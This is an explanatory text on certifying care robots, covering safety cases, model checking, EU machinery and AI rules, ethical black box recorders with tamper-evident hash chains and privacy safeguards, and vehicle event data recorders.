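Suppose a care robot drives at up to 0.8 metres per second and has a laser scanner that sweeps the area around it just above the floor. The manufacturer claims that the robot stops before touching a person. This wording is too loose, because a person could walk into the robot after it has stopped. The manufacturer should instead claim that the robot is stationary by the time anyone comes into contact with it.

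The manufacturer first has to calculate how far away the robot must detect someone. Suppose the robot is moving at 0.8 metres per second towards a person who is walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second. If the scanner and program take 0.2 seconds to react, and the brakes reduce the robot's speed by 1 metre per second every second, the robot takes another 0.8 seconds to stop. It travels 0.16 metres before it starts to brake and 0.32 metres while braking, and the person walks 1.6 metres during that full second. The total is 2.08 metres, so the manufacturer might set the robot to stop whenever someone comes within 2.3 metres.

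The claim now depends on five narrower claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner detects anyone within 2.3 metres | Tests with people of different sizes, clothes and postures | People unlike those in the tests |
| The program orders a stop whenever the scanner detects someone that close | Mathematical proof | Whether the proof describes the installed software |
| The robot stops within 0.32 metres of starting to brake | Measurements on several floors, with a full load and worn brakes | Wet or sloping floors |
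| The robot stops if the scanner, a cable or the power fails | Tests that disconnect each part in turn | Partial faults, such as a dirty lens |
| Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second | Observation of people in care homes | Running children |

All five claims have to be true, so more evidence for a strong one cannot make up for a weak one. The weakest is probably detection. Suppose the manufacturer stages 3,000 encounters and the scanner detects the person every time. If the true chance of missing someone is *p*, the chance of 3,000 successes is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1 in 1,000. The tests therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only miss rates above 1 in 1,000. A robot that encounters people 50 times a day could still miss someone about 18 times a year. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the manufacturer would need about 30,000 encounters without a miss.

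Even that calculation is valid only if the tests resemble real life. If nobody in the tests lay on the floor with an arm below the laser beam, the results don't cover that case, which a care robot is quite likely to encounter. The certifier might ask for a second sensor, or for a robot so light and slow that touching someone would do no harm.

The example also has a validation problem, because a robot that stops 2.3 metres from Rose cannot hand her a drink. The manufacturer would have to add a slower mode for approaching people, with its own calculation and tests.

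### What model checking can prove

If the robot's decision program consists of explicit rules, a proof can cover every case for that program. In model checking, a separate program works through every state the decision program can reach, for every combination of inputs, and checks whether a stated property always holds. This method suits belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs like the one behind the why-button prototype. That program is written in Gwendolen, a language with its own model checker.

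A certifier might want to establish that whenever the robot believes someone has fallen, it will call for help. In the notation of temporal logic, this is

□ (B fallen → ◇ A call_for_help)

where □ means "always", B "the program believes", → "implies", ◇ "at some later point" and A "the program performs the action". If the property fails, the model checker produces a sequence of steps that leads to the failure. For example, it might find that the plan for calling help has "the network is connected" as its guard, so that the program does nothing when the network is down. Testers could easily overlook that combination, but a model checker tries them all.

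The number of possible states limits the method, because each additional yes-or-no belief can double it. Twenty such beliefs can produce more than a million states. Designers therefore keep the decision program small and leave tasks such as steering to other software. Charisi and colleagues point out that rule-based programs can let the customer choose some settings, because it is possible to check in advance that no setting breaks a more general rule.

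The proof is also about the program's beliefs, which can be wrong. Rose's robot could have satisfied the property above and still left her on the floor, because it never believed she had fallen. Charisi and colleagues note that there are many ways to convert continuous sensor readings into the yes-or-no statements a program reasons with, and model checking assumes that conversion is correct. The phrase "at some later point" is also weak, because it allows a call the next morning. A certifier who wanted a call within a minute would have to include that deadline in the property.

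### Why the same proof is not available for a large neural network

Suppose the care robot detected people with a camera and a neural network instead of a laser scanner. A small colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, so no program could test the network on every possible image.

Other methods can prove facts about whole ranges of inputs. In 2017 a team at Stanford University used one on networks of 300 artificial neurons that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. These networks had only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, so the team could specify in numbers what advice was correct. The team also showed that proving such facts is, in general, an NP-complete problem, which means no known method solves it quickly in every case. Networks that interpret camera images can be much larger, with millions or billions of adjustable values.

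Even with a faster method, engineers could not prove that a network detects every person, because they would first have to define which combinations of pixels contain a person, and they train networks because they have no such definition. They can prove narrower facts, for example that slightly brightening one particular photograph does not change the network's answer, but that proof does not cover photographs nobody has taken yet.

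Designers can reduce the problem by limiting what the network controls. With the division of work that Luckcuck and colleagues proposed, a certifier can have proof of how the BDI program makes decisions, and statistics on how well the networks recognize objects. If a single network turns camera images directly into movements, the certifier has only statistics, unless the robot has a separate stopping device.

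### The EU Machinery Regulation

*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a "building code" for AI, under which nobody can sell a system until an authority has approved it. European law requires such approval for only a few products, and in most cases manufacturers certify their own products.

The main law for robots will be the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Until then an older directive applies, and machines that reached the market under it can stay on sale. The regulation excludes cars. It also excludes household appliances subject to the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment, so a manufacturer might argue that the regulation does not cover a robot in a private flat.

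For most machines, the manufacturer checks the design, declares that it meets the safety requirements and attaches the CE mark. If a machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, the manufacturer must go to a notified body, an independent organisation appointed to assess products. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether this includes a network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale. For devices that detect people without learning, such as the laser scanner in the example, manufacturers can do the assessment themselves only if they follow official standards or specifications that cover all the relevant requirements.

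Manufacturers must keep technical documentation for at least ten years. It includes the risk assessment, design drawings and test results. If an autonomous machine relies on sensor data for safety, the documentation should also describe the system's capabilities, limitations and data, and how the manufacturer tested the system. National authorities can demand the source code of safety software only if they give reasons and need the code to check compliance.

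The regulation also requires two kinds of record:

| Record | Machines | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions, and the versions of safety software installed after the machine went on sale | All machines with such software | Five years after each upload |
| Data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems | Autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour | One year after collection |

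Both records are kept "exclusively" to show a national authority, after it makes a reasoned request, that the machine complies with the safety requirements. The regulation gives Rose, her family and accident investigators no right to see them, so an investigator would need some other legal power.

The records might not explain Rose's accident anyway. They cover safety functions, and a manufacturer could argue that a fall alarm isn't one, because safety functions protect people from the machine and the alarm protects Rose from other dangers. The manufacturer could use the same argument against applying the rule that losing a network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, which otherwise seems to fit her case exactly.

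The European Union also requires autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour to explain to their operators, where relevant, what they are going to do and why. This duty covers only planned actions, so it does not give operators a right to ask afterwards why a machine did something.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems before they go on the market. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the documentation must contain, starting with the system's purpose, its version and the other hardware and software it interacts with. According to the Act's introductory text, reproduced by Springlex (2024), the documentation should also cover the system's limitations, algorithms, training data, testing and risk management, and developers should keep it up to date while the system is in use. Separate provisions of the Act require logging.

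Here too, developers do much of the assessment themselves. Among the high-risk uses that the Act lists, only biometric systems may need a notified body. Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* (2024) shows that developers of these systems can choose whether to use one if they have applied the official standards. For AI inside a regulated product, the rules for that product matter more. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that if those rules let a manufacturer assess its own product, adding high-risk AI does not by itself make an outside assessment necessary.

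The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery out of most of the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. That will be accurate if the Commission meets its deadline.

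As of December 2026, the dates are:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, including its two records | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act documentation and assessment for listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for high-risk AI in other regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

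### UL 4600 for automated vehicles

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The safety organisation UL first published it in 2020 and issued a third edition in 2023. Like IEEE 7001, it is voluntary.

A manufacturer that follows UL 4600 has to write a safety case and have an independent assessor examine it. The standard has long lists of hazards and mistakes that the safety case must address, such as unusual road users, sensor faults and poor maintenance, which makes it harder for the manufacturer to overlook a known problem. It does not specify a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate, and it leaves the manufacturer to propose what counts as safe enough, so a great deal depends on how independent and stubborn the assessor is.

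### Whether documents can show that a system is safe

The main objection to these checks is that documents show that a manufacturer followed a process, not that its product is safe. Under the Machinery Regulation, if a national authority finds that a machine is dangerous even though it meets every requirement, it must make the company remove the danger or take the machine off the market.

A safety case can also be wrong. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case had been completed the year before, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that it was full of errors and had missed the most serious dangers. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as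 paperwork.

The best reply is that a safety case makes specific claims that data from real use can prove wrong. UL 4600 requires manufacturers to choose measurements that would reveal a false claim and to keep collecting them once the vehicles are on the road. The maker of the care robot could add a bumper that detects contact. Each time the bumper touched a person the scanner had missed, the manufacturer would know that the weakest claim in its safety case had failed, even if nobody was hurt. With 50 encounters per robot per day, a thousand robots would produce 30,000 encounters in less than a day.

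This doesn't fully answer the objection. The first users face the risk while the manufacturer collects the data, and a software update can make the earlier data irrelevant. Someone also has to look at the results and be willing to act on them.

European rules for machinery make little use of such data so far. A notified body's certificate lasts for up to five years. If the design, the standards and the state of the art have not changed, the manufacturer can renew it by confirming this and sending up-to-date drawings and photographs. The notified body does no new tests, and the manufacturer does not have to send accident records. Manufacturers must also act and inform the authorities if they have reason to believe that a machine is dangerous and breaks the rules, but a manufacturer that doesn't look for missed detections may never have such a reason.

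The requirements due by August 2028 should improve this, because they must reflect the AI Act's rules on monitoring products after sale. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans under the Act, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The plans will be more useful if manufacturers have to measure the things that could prove their safety claims false. For Rose's robot, those measurements would have included how often it lost contact with its sensors and how long each gap lasted.

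## What an ethical black box records, and how the record is protected

A manufacturer's measurements could show how often robots like Rose's lose contact with their sensors, but an investigator needs to know what happened in her flat that day. An ethical black box is meant to record this. In 2022 Winfield and colleagues published a draft open standard for these recorders, so that investigators would not have to learn a new format for every robot. The draft covers social robots, which are robots that interact with people, and is free for anyone to use.

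The robot's control program sends the recorder the robot's sensor readings, the positions it commands the motors to reach, the positions they reach, and its decisions. The recorder sends nothing back. It can be a program on the robot's own computer, a program on another computer, or part of a separate box, which the draft does not specify.

### Records and fields

The recorder keeps three types of record:

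| Record | How many | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Meta data (MD) | One | The robot's name and manufacturer, the person responsible for it, and the recorder's name and version |
| Data data (DD) | One | The number of robot records, the dates and times of the oldest and newest, and where the next one will go |
| Robot data (RD) | As many as fit | What the robot sensed, decided and did |

Each record starts with its type, size, date and time, and ends with a checksum, a short code calculated from the rest of the record. When the recorder runs out of space, it overwrites the oldest robot record.

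Almost all the evidence is in the robot data, which can include these fields:

| Subject | Fields |
|---|---|
| Motors and joints | Demanded position, actual position |
| Sensors | Touch, infrared, line-following, gyroscope, accelerometer, temperature |
| Sound and images | Microphone clips, single camera frames |
| Conversation | The user's commands and the robot's replies, as text |
| Decisions | A four-digit code, with a reason in words |
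| Condition | Battery level, Wi-Fi connection and signal strength |
| Other | Anything the manufacturer wants to add |

Some of these fields are most useful in pairs. If the demanded position of a wheel changed but its actual position did not, the wheel was probably stuck. If neither changed, the program never commanded the wheel to move. The log stores a spoken command as text from the robot's speech recognition, which may have transcribed it incorrectly. An investigator who also had the sound clip could check whether Rose had asked for help and the robot had recorded different words.

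### A sample record, line by line

The draft includes a sample record from a simple robot with two wheels and eight infrared sensors, which detect nearby objects:

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| RD | This is a robot data record |
| recS 017:00000nnn | It has 17 fields; "nnn" stands in for the number of characters |
| ebbD 2022:04:20 | The recorder's date was 20 April 2022 |
| ebbT 16:40:20:000 | The recorder's time was 20 seconds after 16:40 |
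| batL 255 | Battery level, probably full, since 255 is the highest number that fits in one byte |
| actV 001:-175.54 | Actual angle of the left wheel |
| actV 002:102.09 | Actual angle of the right wheel |
| irSe 001:0.05 (sensors 2 to 5 are the same) | Five infrared sensors gave a low reading |
| irSe 006:0.23 | Sensor 6 gave the highest reading |
| irSe 007:0.15 | Sensor 7 gave the next highest |
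| irSe 008:0.05 | Sensor 8 gave a low reading |
| decC 0020:obstacle detected | Decision 20, which for this robot means turning left to avoid an obstacle on the right, and the reason |
| wifi 1:255 | The robot was connected, with a good signal |
| chkS CFA3569A | Checksum |

An investigator could work out from this record that something was probably close to sensors 6 and 7, and that the program decided to turn left because of it. The record does not show whether the robot then turned, so the investigator would have to compare the wheel angles with those in the next record.

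For Rose's robot, the Wi-Fi line would have been the most useful. From the previous evening on, it would have read 0 instead of 1 whenever the connection was down, showing when each gap began and ended.

### What a two-second interval misses

The recorder doesn't save every field equally often. The draft suggests saving motor positions and short-range sensor readings every 2 seconds and a camera frame every 10 seconds, or less often if the robot moves slowly. It saves commands and replies when they occur. The draft's example log begins like this:

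| Time | What the recorder saves |
|---|---|
| 08:40:22.0 | Motors, battery and infrared sensors |
| 08:40:24.0 | Motors, battery and infrared sensors |
| 08:40:25.0 | Camera frame |
| 08:40:26.0 | Motors, battery and infrared sensors |
| 08:40:27.1 | The user's command "Halt" |
| 08:40:28.0 | Motors, battery and infrared sensors |

A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 2 metres in the 2 seconds between motor records. It could hit someone's leg halfway and carry on, and neither record would contain the impact. If an event lasts *t* seconds, where *t* is less than 2, the chance that a record falls within it is *t*/2, or 10% for a bump that lasts a fifth of a second.

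The care robot in the safety-case example took one second to react to a person and stop. Half the time, a recorder with this interval would save nothing during that second. In those cases, the investigator would see the robot driving at full speed and then standing still, with no reading of when the scanner detected the person or how hard the robot braked.

Other robots produce data much faster. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) describes a research robot whose arm exchanges data with its controller 1,000 times a second and whose hand does so 333 times a second. A recorder that saved one set of readings every 2 seconds would keep only one in 2,000 from that arm. An investigator rarely needs all of them, but that is very few for an accident involving contact with a person.

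The 2-second interval is only a suggested default, and a manufacturer can choose a shorter one. The robot could also hold the last few seconds of detailed readings in temporary memory and save them if it detects a jolt, much as car recorders do. That would work for a collision, but not for Rose's fall, because her robot never detected it.

### How much storage the recorder needs

Storage is not a good reason for the long interval. A record like the sample takes up about 230 characters once it includes the robot's own clock time, so recording every 2 seconds produces about 10 megabytes a day. Recording ten times a second would produce about 200 megabytes a day, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel only 10 centimetres between records.

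Images need far more. The example log contains camera frames of 307,200 bytes. The draft stores images in hexadecimal, which uses two characters for each byte, so each frame takes up 614,400 characters. One frame every 10 seconds makes 8,640 frames a day:

614,400 × 8,640 = 5,308,416,000 characters, or about 5.3 gigabytes

| Data | Interval | Storage per day |
|---|---|---|
| Motors and sensors | 2 seconds | 10 MB |
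| Motors and sensors | 0.1 seconds | 200 MB |
| Camera frames | 10 seconds | 5.3 GB |
| Sound of ordinary speech quality | Continuous | 5.5 GB |

The figure for sound is based on 16,000 two-byte samples a second, again stored in hexadecimal. A 64-gigabyte memory card would hold about six days of images and sound, which would have been plenty for Rose's accident.

The image figure is probably too high for a real robot. The number 307,200 is the pixel count of a 640 by 480 image, but the draft's images are JPEGs, which are compressed and usually need much less than a byte per pixel. Storing the images as binary files instead of hexadecimal would also halve the total, but hexadecimal keeps the whole log in plain text, which an investigator can open on any computer.

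### Gaps and mistakes in the draft

Winfield called the standard draft 0.1. In *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Robohub, 2022), he described it as incomplete because it covers only the data and their format. The draft needs quite a few corrections, and he asked readers to suggest them.

The most serious problem is that the decision field is optional. A log without decisions would not reach level 3 for investigators in IEEE 7001. The fields for sensors, motors, commands and replies are also optional. Apart from the opening details, a robot record has to contain only the time on the robot's own clock and a checksum, so a manufacturer could follow the format and record almost nothing. The draft could have required every field that a robot is able to fill, which would still allow the necessary flexibility for, say, a robot that has no gyroscope readings to record.

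The manufacturer or operator also chooses the decision codes, and the recorder does not have to contain a list of what they mean. An investigator who found code 0020 with no reason beside it would have to ask the company under investigation what it meant. If a neural network turns camera images directly into movements, there may be no separate decision to give a code to.

The checksum can reveal accidental damage to a record, such as corruption caused by a faulty memory card. If one character changes, the checksum calculated from the record will almost certainly no longer match the stored one. The checksum does not protect against deliberate changes, because anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum to replace the old one.

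The draft also gives three different lengths for the checksum. It is 4 characters long in the table of the general record structure and 8 hexadecimal characters long in the tables for each record type. A note specifies a 64-bit code, which would take 16 hexadecimal characters. Programmers who followed different pages could produce recorders that could not read each other's files.

The examples contain mistakes too. The sample record leaves out the robot's own clock time, which the draft requires, and its Wi-Fi strength of 255 doesn't fit in the two digits allowed. In the example log, the command "Run" appears between records from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40 but is timed at 08:40:27.1, the same as the earlier "Halt". This looks like a copying error, but in a real investigation someone would have to establish whether the robot had stood still for about 12 seconds or had received contradictory commands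 at the same moment.

A robot left running after an accident could eventually overwrite the evidence, because the draft includes no command to freeze the log. Rose's robot, for example, kept moving around after she fell, and its recorder would have kept saving new data over the old. The draft also doesn't explain how to replace records of different lengths, and a single camera frame takes up as much space as about 2,700 motor records.

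The single meta data record describes the robot as it is now. If the manufacturer updated the software, the log could contain data from two versions with nothing to show where the second began. The EU's Machinery Regulation will require a separate record of safety software versions, which would help where it applies.

### Robots that read their own recorder

Winfield and colleagues concede that a robot breaks the one-way rule if it uses its own recorder to answer "why did you just do that?", because its control program has to read from the recorder.

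The rule is meant to prevent three problems. If the control program waits for an answer from the recorder, a slow or broken recorder can delay the robot. A connection for reading also lets faulty or malicious software on the robot send instructions to the recorder, perhaps to delete records. And if the robot uses past records to decide what to do next, the recorder becomes a possible cause of an accident.

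Even the team's own test did not have a strictly one-way connection. Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 3* (2021) describes a recorder for a simulated e-puck, a small educational robot. Once a second, the recorder sent the robot a dummy message that contained no instructions but prompted it to reply with its data. Winfield expected a recorder inside a robot to work differently, for example by reading the robot's data from shared memory.

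The simplest way to avoid the conflict is to keep two copies. The robot sends each record to the ethical black box and also to an ordinary log on its own computer, and the why function reads only the ordinary log. This takes more storage, but the ordinary log could leave out images and keep only a day or two of decisions. After an accident, an investigator could compare the two copies. If they differed, the robot might have given Rose an answer based on data that the protected record did not contain.

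A separate computer could also read the recorder and answer the user through a phone or its own loudspeaker, without any connection to the robot's controls. Fernández-Becerra, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2024) built a similar system, described in *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents*. One module records the robot's data, another removes irrelevant messages and links related ones, and a language model uses the result to answer questions. The system was designed to give the language model reliable material, but it could also satisfy the one-way rule if the answers never reached the control program.

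Protecting the record does not stop the language model from misreading it or inventing a cause.

### Hash chains

A recorder can use a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint calculated from the data, to reveal deliberate changes. The usual method, SHA-256, produces a fingerprint of 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing a single letter of the data produces a very different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same one.

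In a hash chain, the recorder calculates each fingerprint from the new record together with the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ + rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, + means joining the two together, and H is the hash calculation. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every record before it. Suppose the recorder in Rose's robot saved three records. The fingerprints here are invented and shortened to four characters:

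| Record | Contents | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16:40:20, Wi-Fi connected | B260 (random start) | 7A3F |
| 2 | 16:40:22, Wi-Fi lost | 7A3F | C914 |
| 3 | 16:40:24, driving to living room | C914 | 5E08 |

Someone who wants to hide the fault changes record 2 to "Wi-Fi connected". Its fingerprint is now 21BD, but record 3 still contains C914, so anyone who checks the chain will see that record 2 has changed.

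A more careful forger would also recalculate record 3, giving it a new fingerprint, say 88F1. The chain would then be consistent, and nothing inside the recorder would reveal the change. Only someone with a copy of the original last fingerprint, 5E08, kept outside the recorder could detect it. The same is true if the forger deletes record 3, because the first two records still form a valid chain. This matters for accidents because the end of the log is often the part somebody would want to remove.

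In *Traceable World State*, Li (2026) tested a hash chain on data from 103 simulated runs of a humanoid robot. In separate trials on each run, Li changed a record, deleted one from the middle, swapped two neighbouring records and duplicated one. Checking the chain revealed all 412 changes. The fingerprints and other additions made the logs only 1.72% larger.

Adding records was slow because the program rechecked the whole chain before each addition. Building a log of 500 records one at a time took 52 seconds, while checking the finished log took 0.14 seconds. Li expects a different design to fix this, such as one that checks records in batches. The tests did not include a log with its last records removed, which checking the chain alone could not have detected.

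Once record 1 has been overwritten, nobody can recalculate its fingerprint, 7A3F. But the chain can still be checked from record 2 onwards if someone has kept that fingerprint as a trusted starting point.

### Signatures and copies held elsewhere

A fingerprint does not show who wrote a record, so the recorder can also add a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a matching public key. The signature stops strangers from adding false records, but not a manufacturer that has kept a copy of the secret key.

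*Black Block Recorder* (White, Caiazza and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for cases where a manufacturer might alter or cut short a log after an accident. The robot and the recorder have separate keys, and both must sign. The recorder's key stays in a part of the processor that is isolated from other software. The fingerprints then go to a blockchain, a shared list that many computers keep, so that no single owner can rewrite it. Someone who stole both keys could add false records from then on, but could not change the fingerprints already on the list.

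Only the fingerprints leave the robot, so outsiders can check the log without reading it. White and colleagues start each chain with a random number. Otherwise, two logs that began with the same message would have the same first fingerprint, which could reveal something about their contents.

The full log of a TurtleBot3, a small research robot, grows by about 1.4 megabytes a second, or 121 gigabytes a day. The draft standard leaves out much of this data. Sending a fingerprint for every message would use an estimated 400 kilobits a second of the robot's internet connection. Sending one fingerprint a second for each of the robot's 20 types of data would use about 110 kilobits a second, roughly 1% of the rate at which the log grows. In tests on a laptop processor, the system lost about as few messages as an ordinary recorder until the processor was overloaded.

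Fernández-Becerra and colleagues used Ethereum, a public blockchain where anyone can check whether a fingerprint exists and when it arrived. They also reduced the number of fingerprints, but their method seems riskier than White and colleagues'. White and colleagues' recorder adds every message to the chain and publishes only some of the fingerprints, so a change to any message still affects the next published fingerprint. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues add only selected messages to the chain, so someone could alter the messages in between without affecting any fingerprint.

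A single care robot probably doesn't need a blockchain, but it does need someone other than the manufacturer to hold recent fingerprints. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes a similar point about Amazon's logging service for cloud software, which protects logs well but depends on trust in Amazon, so it fails if Amazon is a party to the dispute. A care regulator, an insurer or Rose's family could hold copies of her robot's fingerprints. *Accountability of Things* (2023) proposes that smart devices keep receipts for each other's logs, so a neighbour's device could also store the robot's fingerprints.

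How often the robot sends fingerprints also matters, because anyone with access to the robot can alter a record undetected until its fingerprint has been sent. A robot that sent one signed fingerprint a minute, at White and colleagues' minimum of 965 bytes each, would send about 1.4 megabytes a day. But Rose's robot kept losing its connection, so its fingerprints would have had to wait until the network came back. The records from those gaps were the important ones, and they would have been the least protected.

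These protections don't ensure that the original data is accurate. If a sensor is faulty, or the manufacturer's program records "connected" when the network is down, the chain will preserve the false record unchanged.

### Surviving the accident

A record also has to survive the accident physically. Winfield and colleagues proposed a rugged unit, like the recorders in aircraft and cars, but the draft standard does not yet specify the hardware. A care robot is less likely to be in a high-speed crash than to fall downstairs, get soaked, run out of battery or be thrown away before anyone investigates.

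*Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, 2022) describes a recorder designed for robots that move beds and trolleys around hospitals. The recorder was meant to have its own power supply so that it could keep working if the robot's failed. The prototype was a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a credit card, which saved data to a memory card. The team planned to copy the data to a central server whenever the robot finished a job and returned to its charger.

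The server copy would survive the loss of the robot, but it would lack the last job if the robot never reached the charger. It would also put the complete data, not just the fingerprints, in another place where somebody could read or steal it.

### Privacy in a home with a recorder

A care robot that saved a camera frame every 10 seconds would take up to 8,640 photographs a day in Rose's home. Some would show her getting dressed, and others would show the neighbour, the cleaner and other visitors, most of whom would never have agreed to be photographed. In *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) expected a recorder in this kind of home to store the robot's video, voice recordings of conversations, data from sensors around the flat, and the robot's estimate of how the user was. In a World Economic Forum article (2022), the recorder's developers went further and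 wanted it to save everything a robot acts on, which for some robots could include brainwaves.

In 2017, Charisi and colleagues named privacy as a problem that needed research, along with what to record, how often and over what period. The 2022 draft partly covers the last three questions, but it has no rules about encryption, who may read the log or when to delete it.

People have reason to worry about where such data might go. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) found that a Unitree G1 humanoid sent data about its condition and surroundings to servers in China every 300 seconds without notifying its users. This was the manufacturer's reporting system, not an ethical black box, but a recorder containing images and conversations would be a much more attractive target.

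Saving the robot's conclusions, such as "no person detected", instead of its images would protect privacy, but only an image could show whether the program had failed to recognise Rose while she was lying in full view of the camera. Blurring faces would give visitors some protection and still show someone on the floor, although people who know Rose would recognise her from her flat.

Keeping different data for different lengths of time would help. The motor, sensor and Wi-Fi records take up only 10 megabytes a day, so a year of them would fit in less than 4 gigabytes. They reveal much less than pictures do, though they could still show when Rose gets up and goes out. The recorder could delete images and sound after two or three days unless someone reported an accident. It can delete an image without breaking a hash chain if it stores the image separately and keeps only the image's fingerprint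 in the chain.

Encryption could then control who sees the rest. A recorder might require two keys to open, one held by Rose or her family and one by an independent investigator, so the manufacturer could not look through her photographs on its own. The rules would have to cover cases where the user has died or is too ill to agree.

*Data Recording for Responsible Robotics* (Skerlj, Braun and colleagues, 2023) describes a recorder designed in Germany for GARMI, a humanoid that assists with care. The team based the recorder's four technical requirements on interviews, observation of people at work, ethics and law, including Europe's rules on data protection and medical devices. The recorder displays its data in a form meant for non-experts. The team records every interaction with the robot while aiming to protect older people's anonymity, according to *Robotic interactions in long term care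 require more direct study researchers argue* (McKnight's Senior Living). Those two aims are hard to combine fully, because a record with enough detail to reconstruct an accident will often have enough to identify the person in it.

### Recorders on real robots, and adoption up to 2026

Researchers have built recorders for a variety of machines. Winfield's team developed them for the e-puck and for MIRO, a robot that looks like a small animal. In the e-puck test, the robot sent one 64-byte packet of 16 numbers each second, or only about 5.5 megabytes a day. Those numbers covered the robot's clock, wheels and sensors but not its decisions, even though Robohub had described a decision field a month earlier.

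Moving a recorder from one robot to another takes some work because robots send data in different formats and at different speeds. Mitrevski and colleagues wrote a small program for each type of connection, which converts the data into a common form and can skip changes too small to matter. A settings file lists the data a particular robot can supply. *A Modular and Portable Black Box Recorder for Increased Transparency* (2022) presents another design for use on a range of service robots, with free software that its developers tested on data from real robots. The security firm Alias Robotics describes a secure recorder for the UR10, an industrial arm whose network an attacker might break into.

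Robot developers have their own reasons to record data. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends saving everything from a run, ideally without loss, and having software to replay it, because failures can happen too quickly to follow live. Such logs contain far more than the draft standard specifies. But the developer controls them and can delete them, which limits their use as evidence against the developer.

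The draft standard has made little visible progress. In 2022 Winfield promised further versions, but none seems to have appeared by December 2026. The Responsible Technology Institute reports that the team presented the draft to robotics experts and members of the British Parliament. Lu and colleagues include the ethical black box in their catalogue of good practices for AI, and the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Ethical Black Box in the Context of Human-Robot Dialogue* describes a project to apply the idea to conversations between people and robots. These examples show interest in the idea, but they don't show that manufacturers are using the format.

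One obstacle is that the Robot Operating System already has a recording format, rosbag, which many developers know. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues used it for their recorder, as did White and colleagues. A rosbag can store any message and replay it later, but developers who use it don't have to record decisions or use the same names for them. A future draft might have more success if it specified what a rosbag from a social robot must contain, instead of asking developers to adopt a new kind of file.

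The law may do more to encourage recording than the draft has. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026), which proposes an independent monitor for industrial robots, points out that several European laws now attach consequences to a lack of evidence about how a machine behaved. Under the new Product Liability Directive, for example, a court can presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. This gives the maker of a robot like Rose's a reason to keep a log, though other people may not be able to trust that log.

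## Data recorders in road vehicles, and disputes over access to them

Cars are well ahead of care robots in the use of data recorders. Nearly all new cars carry one, and in many countries the law sets out what it must save. An event data recorder (EDR) saves driving data from the few seconds around a crash. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which only cars with automated driving need, logs whether the driver or the system was in control and when that changed. Carmakers also keep much fuller logs of what the cars' software did, and outsiders have had to fight for access to them.

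### What an event data recorder saves

An EDR is usually part of the computer that fires the airbags. It holds the latest readings in temporary memory and keeps replacing them, so on an ordinary journey it saves nothing. When a crash passes a set threshold, it copies the readings into permanent memory.

In the United States the threshold is a change in speed of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or the firing of an airbag or another single-use restraint. Even very hard braking does not reach it. A car slowing at 9.8 metres per second squared, about the limit for good tyres on a dry road, loses 5.3 km/h in 150 milliseconds.

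The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for car safety, wrote these rules in 2006 as Part 563 of the federal transport regulations. They list 15 items that every recorder must save. Most describe the collision, including how much the speed changed, when the airbags fired and whether the driver wore a seat belt. Only three cover the driving beforehand: speed, accelerator and brake. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) set the recording time for these three at five seconds, with two readings a second.

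NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) increased pre-crash recording from five seconds at two readings a second to 20 seconds at ten readings a second. At 100 km/h, a car travels nearly 14 metres between readings at the old rate and less than 3 metres at the new one. NHTSA had found that five seconds was often too short to explain crashes at intersections or cars running off the road. It expects 20 seconds to cover up to 95% of the stages of crossing an intersection, including a rolling stop or a run red light. The faster rate should also record when a driver briefly presses the wrong pedal.

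Most other countries with such rules follow those of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where governments agree on vehicle regulations. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) keeps the shorter recording time but covers many more items.

| | US rule, original | US rule, extended | UN Regulation 160 (2021 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving data before the crash | 5 seconds, 2 readings a second | 20 seconds, 10 readings a second | 5 seconds, 2 readings a second |
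| Required items | Speed, accelerator, brake | The same | Also steering, rate of turning, anti-lock brakes, stability control, emergency braking, cruise control and lane-keeping functions |
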